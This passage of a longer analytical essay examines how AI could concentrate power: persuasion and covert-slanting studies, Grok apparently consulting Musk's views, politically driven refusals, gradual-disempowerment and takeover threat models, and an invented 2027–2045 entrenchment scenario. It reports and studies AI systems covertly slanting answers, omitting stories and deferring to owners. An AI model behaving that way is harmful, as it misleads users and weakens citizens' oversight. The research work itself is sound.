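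Even if Anthropic won completely, it could not stop the Department from using AI in these ways. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI soon reached a new agreement with the Department, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judge Lin's ruling left the Department free to change suppliers, and the Department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and that loss may discourage the next company from refusing.

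A contractual limit is also weaker than a person's refusal. A police officer who receives an illegal order knows what is being asked and can refuse on the spot. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means to enforce its terms or shut the model down. That was a strong answer to the accusation that it might sabotage a military operation, but it also meant the company could not have stopped a prohibited use. Its refusal did bring the disagreement into public view, much as a general's resignation might, and before two courts.

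### How many people drone warfare still employs

Drones still need a lot of people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone flying for 24 hours, and fewer than 100 to fly an F-16 fighter mission. Many of the 168 were mechanics or analysts who watched the video. AI can take over much of the watching but not the repairs. Ukraine has relied on drones as heavily as any country, yet President Zelensky said in January 2025 that its armed forces had 880,000 people, or more than 20 per thousand inhabitants.

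This is strong evidence that no government can fight a major war today without mass cooperation. It is weaker evidence about repression, because unarmed crowds don't shoot down drones or jam their signals. It is also weak evidence about the next decade. An attack by 1,000 small drones takes 3,000 people if each drone has a crew of three, but only 20 operators, plus whoever loads and maintains the drones, if one person can direct 50. The number of drones per operator is therefore a better warning sign than the number of drones. Cameras can identify protesters but can't detain them, so the equivalent measure for police forces would be the number of officers needed to make an arrest or guard a prison.

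### Could a modest lead defeat nuclear retaliation?

The main obstacle to a country using an AI lead to conquer others is nuclear retaliation. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could help find them by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or picking out a submarine's sound from ocean noise.

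An attacker would need near-perfect results, however. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 66% chance of destroying all four (0.9⁴), which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives and can retaliate. Missile defences might stop some of the surviving warheads. But if a first strike destroyed 95% of a country's 300 warheads and defences stopped 80% of the rest, three would still get through.

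A modest lead in software is unlikely to produce that kind of success. An attacker would also need sensors, missiles and interceptors, which take years to build, and its rival could respond with decoys and more launchers. The biggest exception would be a weakness that affected the whole arsenal at once. The calculation for four independent submarines would not apply to a new sensor that revealed every submarine, or to a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders. Even then, the attacker could hardly test its method beforehand, and it could lose several cities if it made a mistake.

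Fear of a breakthrough could still be dangerous. A country that doubted its ability to retaliate might keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning. Some strategists already propose threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Nuclear weapons also protect governments from outside pressure, whatever they do at home, so a nuclear-armed ruler who had replaced most of the police with machines would have little to fear from a foreign army.

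## How to judge whether a few owners can steer what people know and believe

Soldiers, voters and workers can resist a ruler only if they know what is happening and can tell what others think. 80,000 Hours calls damage to people's ability to know these things "epistemic interference" and lists it as one of the ways AI could concentrate power. In its hypothetical scenario, a president proposes blocking a merger that would put 60% of American AI compute under one company. People ask their AI advisers, which run on models from the two merging companies, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

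An owner could use AI to argue openly for a position, to slant the answers of an assistant that people consult for other reasons, or to decide which sources and stories reach people. Today's models can do all of this, so none of it requires an intelligence explosion or faster growth.

### What open persuasion can do

AI already persuades people better than human experts do in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three on political attitudes, people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved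 opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which claims were false. An owner with a weak case would therefore lose little persuasive power by making up claims.

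But people have to sit through the argument. Conversations in the attitude experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants had signed up for a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

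The 1-point figure is uncertain. The measured effect was 0.034 standard deviations, while a simple comparison between two of the groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations if the groups were about equal in size. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, but the true effect could be zero or a few points.

Sceptics think the laboratory results have yet to matter in the real world. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that any campaign or intelligence agency can now use superhuman persuaders, but that there is no evidence that they work outside the laboratory. American campaigns have started using AI to text with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

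### Whether a slow campaign would add up

A company that runs an assistant could keep slanting it for years, so it matters how quickly the effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, usually 10, and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 70% of any shift survives eight weeks. A covert campaign that adds 1 point every eight weeks would then level off at 1/(1 − 0.7), or a little over 3 points. This estimate is rough because it combines two different experiments. If part of each shift were permanent, the total would keep rising.

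In both experiments, participants could still follow the news and talk to friends who had not heard the same arguments. The covert chatbot also argued against opinions that people already held. An owner might be much more persuasive about an obscure bill or an unknown candidate, especially if several assistants and a social network all favored the same side. No experiment has tested this case, which matters most for concentrated power.

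### When a small shift decides an election

Suppose a covert campaign shifts opinion by 1 point among an assistant's users, who make up 40% of voters. Opinion among all voters then shifts by 0.4 points. If the voters who change their minds switch from one of two parties to the other, the gap between the parties changes by 0.8 points, because one party loses what the other gains.

That would have been enough to change the result of the 2016 American presidential election. Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 percentage points each, and he would have lost without them. But the example overstates the owner's influence, because some users already agree with the owner's position, and people can change their mind about a policy without changing their vote.

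| Assumption | Voters who can be moved | Shift among them | Shift in the total | Change in the gap between two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user can be moved | 40% | 1 point | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Half the users already agree | 20% | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Half already agree, and the campaign lasts for years | 20% | 3 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Half already agree, and only one in ten of those persuaded changes their vote | 20% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points | 0.04 points |

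Even the smallest of these would have reversed the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Elections this close are rare, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. Under proportional representation, 0.4 points is worth less than one seat in a parliament of 200, unless a party is close to the minimum share needed to enter. In Germany's 2025 election, the party BSW won 4.98% of the vote and missed the 5% threshold.

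A swing this small would not entrench anyone, since the losing side could make up the difference by becoming slightly more popular. It would also be almost impossible to spot in opinion polls, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Anyone looking for this kind of campaign has to examine the assistant instead.

### Slanted assistants

Covert arguments may have had so little effect because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Bias could matter more when they ask for help with a political decision. Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had Democrats and Republicans form opinions and divide up a budget with help from a model that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. Participants weren't told which model they had. In both parties, their opinions and budgets moved towards the model's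 bias. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that recognising a chatbot's bias gave people little protection against it.

An owner's views have already influenced a widely used chatbot. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering. Daily Herald's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* describes Grok doing this for a question about the Middle East that didn't mention him. According to Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. Within a week of the launch, xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it to rely on independent analysis.

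This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, since the computer scientist Talia Ringer also thought the model had probably misread whose opinion people were asking for. It is much stronger evidence that steering would be easy. xAI tried to correct the behaviour for every user with a sentence or two, and it could have added one pushing the other way. Users caught the problem because Grok displayed its searches. They would have found it much harder to catch a preference the company had trained into the model.

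The change from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 shows why a single bias score can miss a shift in a model's answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six companies' AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in their politics. A separate comparison tested the two Grok versions on abortion, with 10 as the score most favourable to legal access. When pressed, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users answers averaging 9.2 and moderately conservative users answers averaging 1.9, roughly matching each group's views. Five months later, Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with conservatives. If refusals count as neutral, the overall average hardly changed, from 5.10 to 4.72.

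Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended this. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because the earlier answers had been saved. Auditors therefore need to test every major release while it is still available, with users of different political views, and keep the results.

### Governments' preferences

China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. In research described by CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, while Western models refused 0% to 3%. A high refusal rate could just mean that a model is cautious, so *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models identical political requests and changed only the country. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China.

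The models also refused more often to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. This fits the account of protest and coups as coordination games, in which people who privately dislike a government are less dangerous to it if they cannot find out how many others would join them. But users can get around the controls, and Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. The researchers also could not separate the effect of regulation from that of training data or developers' choices.

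These preferences can cross borders, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets whatever restrictions its developer trained into it. American models are affected too, even without a government order. Fortune (2026) reports evidence that Chinese state media in training data can influence how models answer questions about China. It also reports that models from four American companies were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech. PBS reports that researchers found this reluctance even when the request came from a user in Australia. A government can therefore gain some protection from criticism abroad without owning an AI company.

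### Control over sources

A traditional search engine shows a page of links, so users can see that other sources exist. An AI assistant usually gives one answer with a few sources and doesn't show which stories it left out. Omission may therefore influence people more than argument does, because people cannot look for a story they have never heard of.

OpenAI has around a billion users, and Timoneda cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users for Google's AI. These figures are only an upper limit on dependence, since they include people who use AI to write code or plan a holiday. A better measure would be the share of adults who get most of their political news through one assistant and rarely check it elsewhere.

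The number of suppliers can also mislead, because they may not decide independently. China had registered 611 generative AI services by November 2025, according to CEIAS, but all of them had to register with the same regulator before launching. Suppose each of a person's three news sources has a 20% chance of leaving out an important story. If the sources decide independently, the person misses the story 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three follow the same order or rely on the same supplier, the person misses it 20% of the time.

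AI-written reference works could create that kind of shared dependence. xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, launched in October 2025, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as if a more conservative author had written them, while Democratic ones did not shift on average. Grokipedia made conservatives sound more conservative and the most liberal politicians sound more liberal.

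Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia favours Musk's candidates. Its articles about Republicans were not detectably more slanted in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000, although the comparison included only 27 Republicans from those races and 31 others. So the owner's politics may have had less influence than the model's tendency to write about politicians as their supporters would. But one company can rewrite the whole encyclopedia at once, which no single Wikipedia editor can do.

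Omission is easier to test for than persuasion. Auditors could ask every major assistant about the same 100 news stories each week and record which stories and sources were missing from the answers. They should look especially closely at stories that would embarrass the assistant's owner or its government.

### Rivals, distrust and fact-checking

Competition makes it harder for any one owner to steer opinion. In Timoneda's audit, OpenAI's model readily took positions on abortion and Google's Gemma refused every time, while five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change even when users were sceptical. Anyone who compared assistants would notice the differences. Companies also want to keep their customers, which encourages them to let assistants agree with people. An assistant that agrees with everyone is poorly suited to promoting a single view.

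Competition between assistants doesn't guarantee that they will argue for every side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Two campaigns with equal access to the best model would still be unequal if its supplier didn't let it argue for one of them. The choice of supplier also matters because some models are more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

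Distrust of AI has protected people from its persuasion less than one might expect. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, labelling a political message as AI-generated made it no less persuasive, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more. Teaching people about AI may work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found some benefit from a brief lesson.

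AI can also correct false beliefs, but whether it does depends on what the developer allows. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though a later correction reversed the increase. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards would help against a political campaign or a foreign government using someone else's model, but they would do little against the model's owner, who can remove them.

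## How separate gains could combine into power that cannot be taken back

Losing one check on power is rarely decisive, because others remain. An AI assistant that gives slanted answers can't end a strike, and a company that has replaced its staff with AI still has to obey the law. But power becomes much harder to take back if losing one check makes losing the next more likely. This could happen without anyone breaking a law and without any change in economic growth.

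### How one lost check weakens the others

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep enough of them content. Ideas need people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect these ties to loosen as AI takes over people's work, and they call the result gradual disempowerment.

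Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as well as limit it. A government can restrain a company that grows too powerful, and voters can replace a government that won't. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes.

Government payments can replace wages lost to automation but leave people dependent on the government. Suppose a household earns $60,000 and pays $15,000 in tax. After automation it earns nothing, and the government pays it $45,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. The household has as much to spend as before, but it can no longer hurt the government by refusing to work, and the government can now cut off its income.

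Separate gains in power could combine without anyone planning it. Companies automate to keep up with competitors, ministries to save money, and governments for fear of falling behind other countries. 80,000 Hours describes a more deliberate version, in which the wealthy buy political influence, people who seize institutions use them to get richer, and a confused public finds it harder to resist either group.

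But the history of tobacco also suggests that such power can be taken back, because the links between money, opinion and law that helped the industry for decades later helped its opponents. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, attitudes changed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to less than 12% by 2022.

Losses of power can also level off even when they feed back on each other. Suppose workers lose 10% of their leverage over employers, and half of any such loss carries over to their leverage over the government. Half of that loss then carries back to the workplace, because a less attentive government passes worse labour laws. The total loss at work is 10% + 2.5% + 0.6% and so on, which levels off at about 13%. It would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Kulveit and colleagues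 don't estimate how strong these effects are, so they make a good case that a spiral is possible but not that it is likely.

### Rule by a few, or by nobody

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that humanity as a whole will lose influence to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have less and less say. In the worst version, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Extreme power concentration, as Stead and Hobbs define it, is different because a person or small group must hold the power.

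We can tell the two apart by asking whether a country would change course if its ten most powerful people agreed to do so. If it would, power is concentrated in their hands. If it wouldn't, because any company or ministry that slowed down would lose out to one that carried on, they have lost influence along with everyone else.

The difference affects the remedy. Breaking up a dominant AI company takes power away from its owners, but it could also intensify the competition that pushes everyone to hand decisions to AI. Either condition can also turn into the other. A small group that replaces its officials with AI may come to rely on advice it can't check. Once a country has drifted into dependence on a few AI systems, an ambitious minister or executive could seize control of them.

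### Catastrophe with and without a decisive moment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale, and is usually caused by a single superintelligent AI whose effects spread everywhere at once. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems do smaller kinds of damage in particular sectors. The damage builds up and makes society less able to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

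Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and forged media have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the attack, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

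Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

The 2040 story ends in chaos, not in rule by a few people. But slow accumulation could also concentrate power, and it would not need a final shock to do so. People would try to reverse a decision and find that they no longer could.

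### An invented case, 2027 to 2045

A fictional democracy buys most of its AI from two private suppliers. In this scenario, every step is lawful and the country's output grows by 2.5% every year from 2027 to 2045, ending up 56% higher.

1. From 2027 to 2031, ministries move their tax, benefits and licensing work onto the suppliers' systems. The time needed to switch to another supplier rises from 3 months to 18. Auditors and the competition authority could object, but costs are falling. Real evidence supports this step: the US Department of War initially allowed itself six months to phase out Anthropic's products, even after blacklisting the company.
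2. Throughout the period, companies use AI instead of replacing staff who leave. Labour's share of income falls from 54% to 42%. Unions could object, but they have few mass layoffs to organise against, and total pay still rises by 21%. The direction has a precedent. The pace, about 0.7 points a year, is an assumption, since the American labour share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000.
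3. In 2033, parliament raises taxes on AI profits and pays every citizen a dividend. The ten largest taxpayers' share of government revenue rises from 5% to 20% by 2045. The finance ministry could warn against relying on so few companies, but the dividend is popular. Research on oil states gives some support to the idea that such revenue makes governments less responsive. Applying it to AI is an assumption, and Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil.
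4. From 2034, ministries and police forces stop replacing people who retire. The number of people who must obey for the government to keep control falls from 12 per thousand inhabitants to 5. Police unions could object, though none of their members loses a job. Chinese police did hire fewer people after buying AI, but a fall of more than half is an assumption.
5. By 2037, 60% of adults get most of their political news from the suppliers' assistants, up from 15%. The assistants rarely mention disputes about the suppliers' contracts. Journalists and the media regulator could object if they noticed. Assistants can certainly leave stories out, but the effect of years of omission on public opinion is an assumption.
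6. In 2039, after heavy lobbying, parliament declares the systems critical infrastructure. It extends the suppliers' contracts by 15 years and bans strikes by the people who maintain the systems. The share of government AI spending open to competing bids falls from 80% to 10%. Rival firms, unions and the opposition could go to court. Companies often lobby for favourable contracts, but it is an assumption that nobody would manage to stop this law.
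7. In 2043, the opposition wins an election after promising to end the contracts. Officials, relying on analysis from the suppliers' own systems, tell the new ministers that switching would take four years and interrupt the dividend. The government gives up the plan. Parliament used to pass five out of every ten bills that the suppliers opposed, and now it passes none. Voters could object, and just did. This step is entirely an assumption.

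By 2045, perhaps thirty executives and ministers make most decisions about AI, and through those decisions they also make many about work, policing and public spending, although there was no sign of this in the growth figures.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, describes a similar outcome in which elections continue but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In that outcome, the candidate who offers voters the most material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Ordinary growth would make their consent harder to win. In the invented case, pay rises by only 1.1% a year while all other income nearly doubles, so voters might revolt long before 2043.

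### How likely is the whole chain?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. Even if every step is plausible, the whole chain can be unlikely. Suppose five of the steps are essential, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If all seven are essential, it is about 3%.

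Other routes to the same outcome raise the total probability. A government might take over the suppliers, for example, or a president might automate the police first. If three independent routes each have an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22%.

The steps may also share a cause. Suppose half of all democracies have weak courts and a timid press, and each step has a 90% chance of succeeding there but a 30% chance elsewhere. The average is still 60% per step, but the average chance that all five succeed rises to about 30%, nearly all of it from the weaker democracies. Public resistance would have the opposite effect. If each success alarmed more people, so that the chance of success fell from 60% for the first step to 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% for the others, the chance that all five succeed would be less than 1%.

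Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to the truth, so any precise total is suspect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy above 50%. It includes a simulation in which the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways and invites readers to challenge the model's assumptions.

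### Could anything still reverse the outcome?

Whether power in the invented case is entrenched depends on which of the usual remedies still work.

| Possible remedy | What to measure | Invented case, 2027 | Invented case, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Bills passed out of every ten that the suppliers oppose | 5 | 0 |
| Strike | Days that public services can run without their staff | 3 | 60 |
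| Rival firm | Months needed to change supplier | 3 | 48 |
| Foreign power | Whether another country can withhold something essential | Yes, chips | Yes, chips |
| Leader's death or departure | Whether successors change course | Often | Rarely |

By 2045, the people who lost power could no longer reverse the outcome themselves. Only a foreign government could still force a change, by cutting off the country's supply of chips, and it would probably use that leverage for its own benefit rather than to give voters back their say.

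The time needed to change supplier also measures what Stead and Hobbs call technological dependency, where a society can't function without certain AI systems or has lost the alternatives. It is harder to judge whether a remedy still works when nobody has used it for years. A decade without strikes might mean that workers are content or that they know striking is useless, so a failed strike is better evidence that striking no longer works.

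A leader's death is not a reliable way to end a dictatorship. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a leader left in some other way, such as a coup or civil war. Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% of those in which a leader left in another way. Even dictatorships built around one person survive that person's death about 80% of the time, according to Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023).

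Dictators who die in office have usually dealt with their rivals already, while coups tend to happen to regimes in trouble, so these figures don't show that a death makes a regime more stable. But a dictator's death brings down the regime within a year in only about one case in eight, so AI can't weaken this remedy much further.

A ruler's death can change what a regime does even when the regime survives. The Communist Party kept power when Stalin died in 1953, but it released more than a million prisoners within months. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill suggests that AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler is dead. He is writing about AI that can do everything people can, which he expects to bring explosive technological progress.

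His idea of "lock-in escape velocity" is more relevant to ordinary growth. A group that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of lasting all 70 years is 73%. If it faced the same 10% risk every decade, that chance would be only 48%. The 15-year contracts in the invented case work this way, because they give the suppliers time to secure the next extension.

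### Rivals, backlash and the vote

Svolik (2012) argues that dictators face threats from the elites they rule with as well as from the population. In the invented case, each supplier would like the other's contracts and ministers want each other's jobs, so any of them might leak documents or side with the voters. Thirty such people probably could not stay united for decades, but they might not need to. Both suppliers would oppose a law that let in newcomers, even if they disliked each other. And if one of them won the struggle, power would be in even fewer hands, because AI would do the work that the winner once needed allies to do.

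No one coordinates the early steps, so it is doubtful that anyone has gained power. Until 2039, companies, ministers and voters mostly pursue separate aims. Kulveit and colleagues think this is enough for people to lose influence, but extreme concentration also requires someone who can get what they want despite resistance. The suppliers clearly show that ability only in 2043, when an elected government gives up its plan to end their contracts. If their interests were too different for them ever to act together, the country would be seriously dependent on them, but power would not be concentrated.

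In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing feedbacks that make matters worse but not those that would slow the process. People who lose out form unions, parties and movements. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict to start early, because people react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. Countries also differ in how well they protect workers, so a loss of control everywhere at once is unlikely.

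Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back may fall behind their competitors, and that AI could help police stop unrest before it spreads. The Luddites lost, but Hollywood writers won limits on AI in their contracts, so resistance can work while employers still need the people who resist. Slow change gives opponents years to organise but few dramatic events to organise around. In the invented case, their best opportunity is probably the law of 2039.

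*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how well today's institutions serve people. If elections and public debate already do a poor job of correcting mistakes, power may become entrenched in fewer steps. But some of the losses that seem new would then be old problems that AI didn't cause.

Voting is the most direct remedy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people could use their votes to ban AI from critical sectors, license AI-run companies according to their record, or require developers to train their systems differently. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could lose this power while keeping the vote, because institutions bypass human judgement as slow and expensive until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. This theory has little evidence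 behind it so far, and it assumes that governments let their own expertise disappear. A ministry that had kept its own engineers could have checked whether switching suppliers in 2043 would take four years.

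## What earlier concentrations of power show, and how to use them

The invented country loses control of its government over 18 years of steady growth. Real groups have also gained great power while the economy around them grew at an ordinary pace. Their histories can test the claim that power cannot concentrate without an economic boom, but carelessly chosen cases can make almost any story about AI look inevitable.

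### How to choose precedents

To estimate how often a new technology helps a small group take power, researchers need to include groups that had a similar lead and didn't take power, though historians write fewer books about those. If researchers only look for what famous takeovers have in common, they can't tell whether five takeovers happened in ten cases or in 500. Research on oil states is stronger because it compares them with countries that have no oil.

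A fairer method picks cases by how they began. For example, a researcher could list every American firm that had more than half of its industry in 1900 and then look up each firm's share in 1930. The researcher has to fix the rule for inclusion before looking at any outcomes, and then record the same facts for every case:

- the growth rate at the time, and how it compared with earlier decades
- how many years the change took
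- what kind of power the group gained, and over whom
- who resisted
- what ended it, if anything did

The comparison with earlier decades matters because growth of 2% a year is ordinary now but was very fast in 1800. A full list would also include concentrations of power that owed little to new technology, such as those in Hungary and Poland since 2010.

Britain, Venice, Standard Oil and the American nuclear monopoly are a biased sample. The first three are famous because somebody gained a lot of power. The nuclear monopoly partly corrects for this, because the United States had an enormous lead and did not take over the world.

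### Britain, about 1760 to 1870

British output grew by 1.21% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s and by 2.08% a year between the 1800s and the 1850s, according to *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022). Output per head grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead less through fast growth than through having fewer and milder downturns than other countries. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* gives a much higher rate of growth per head, 2.06% a year, for two decades in the mid-nineteenth century. Even that is slower than American growth per head between 1950 and 1973.

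Britain's share of world output rose about threefold between 1700 and 1870. The tables in Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, put it at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. If it rose at a steady rate between 1700 and 1820, it was about 3.9% in 1760 and only a little more than doubled by 1870. The eightfold rise often attributed to the industrial revolution took place over the four centuries between 1500 and 1900, according to a footnote in the Forethought article. Davidson uses the eightfold figure to suggest that AI could take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%.

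The dates matter for the argument about AI, which requires the leader to pass half of world output. The United States now produces about one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. An eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would make that eight for every three, or 73% of the total. A threefold gain would raise its share to half, and a gain like Britain's after 1760 would raise it to about 43%. Britain's experience therefore gives much less support to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest than the eightfold figure implies.

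All these shares are rough. Maddison warns that the estimates for years before 1820 involve more conjecture. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, says Maddison's earlier figures for the period before 1870 involve a large amount of "guesstimation".

On these figures, Britain's share of world output tripled between 1700 and 1870 because British output grew by about 1.3% a year while world output grew by about 0.65%. A gap that small would be hard to notice in any single year. Roughly half of the rise in share came from Britain's faster population growth and half from its faster growth in income per head.

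Britain's military reach grew by more than its share of world output. It defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42 with fewer than 20,000 soldiers and sailors, although a comparison of GDP would have suggested a Chinese victory. China's economy was more than six times the size of Britain's in 1820 and still almost twice as large in 1870. But Britain had far better guns, and its steamships could tow warships up rivers against the wind and current. The peace treaty gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

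Industry explains only part of this. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, before Britain had many factories, and it relied on bribery and local allies as well as its army. More than half of the soldiers Britain sent to China came from India. In 1857, when many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, Britain nearly lost much of northern India. British power still depended on the obedience of a great many people, most of them not British.

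Meanwhile, power was spreading within Britain. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 and again in 1867, when it roughly doubled the electorate. Power was therefore concentrating in these decades if we consider the world's population, but spreading if we consider only Britain's.

Rivals ended Britain's economic lead by copying its technology. As Kokotajlo notes, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. According to Broadberry, American industry produced around 54% more per worker than British industry by about 1870, although the American economy as a whole was still about 10% less productive than Britain's. By about 1910 it was 18% more productive. The British Empire kept expanding until after the First World War, so Britain's control over other countries outlasted the economic lead that had helped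 to build it.

### Venice, 1297 to 1323

The Venetian case is closer to the fear about AI, because a group that had grown rich used lawful votes to shut everyone else out. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* reconstructs how this happened from 8,178 names on the membership lists of the city's parliament, the Great Council, and 381 surviving trade contracts.

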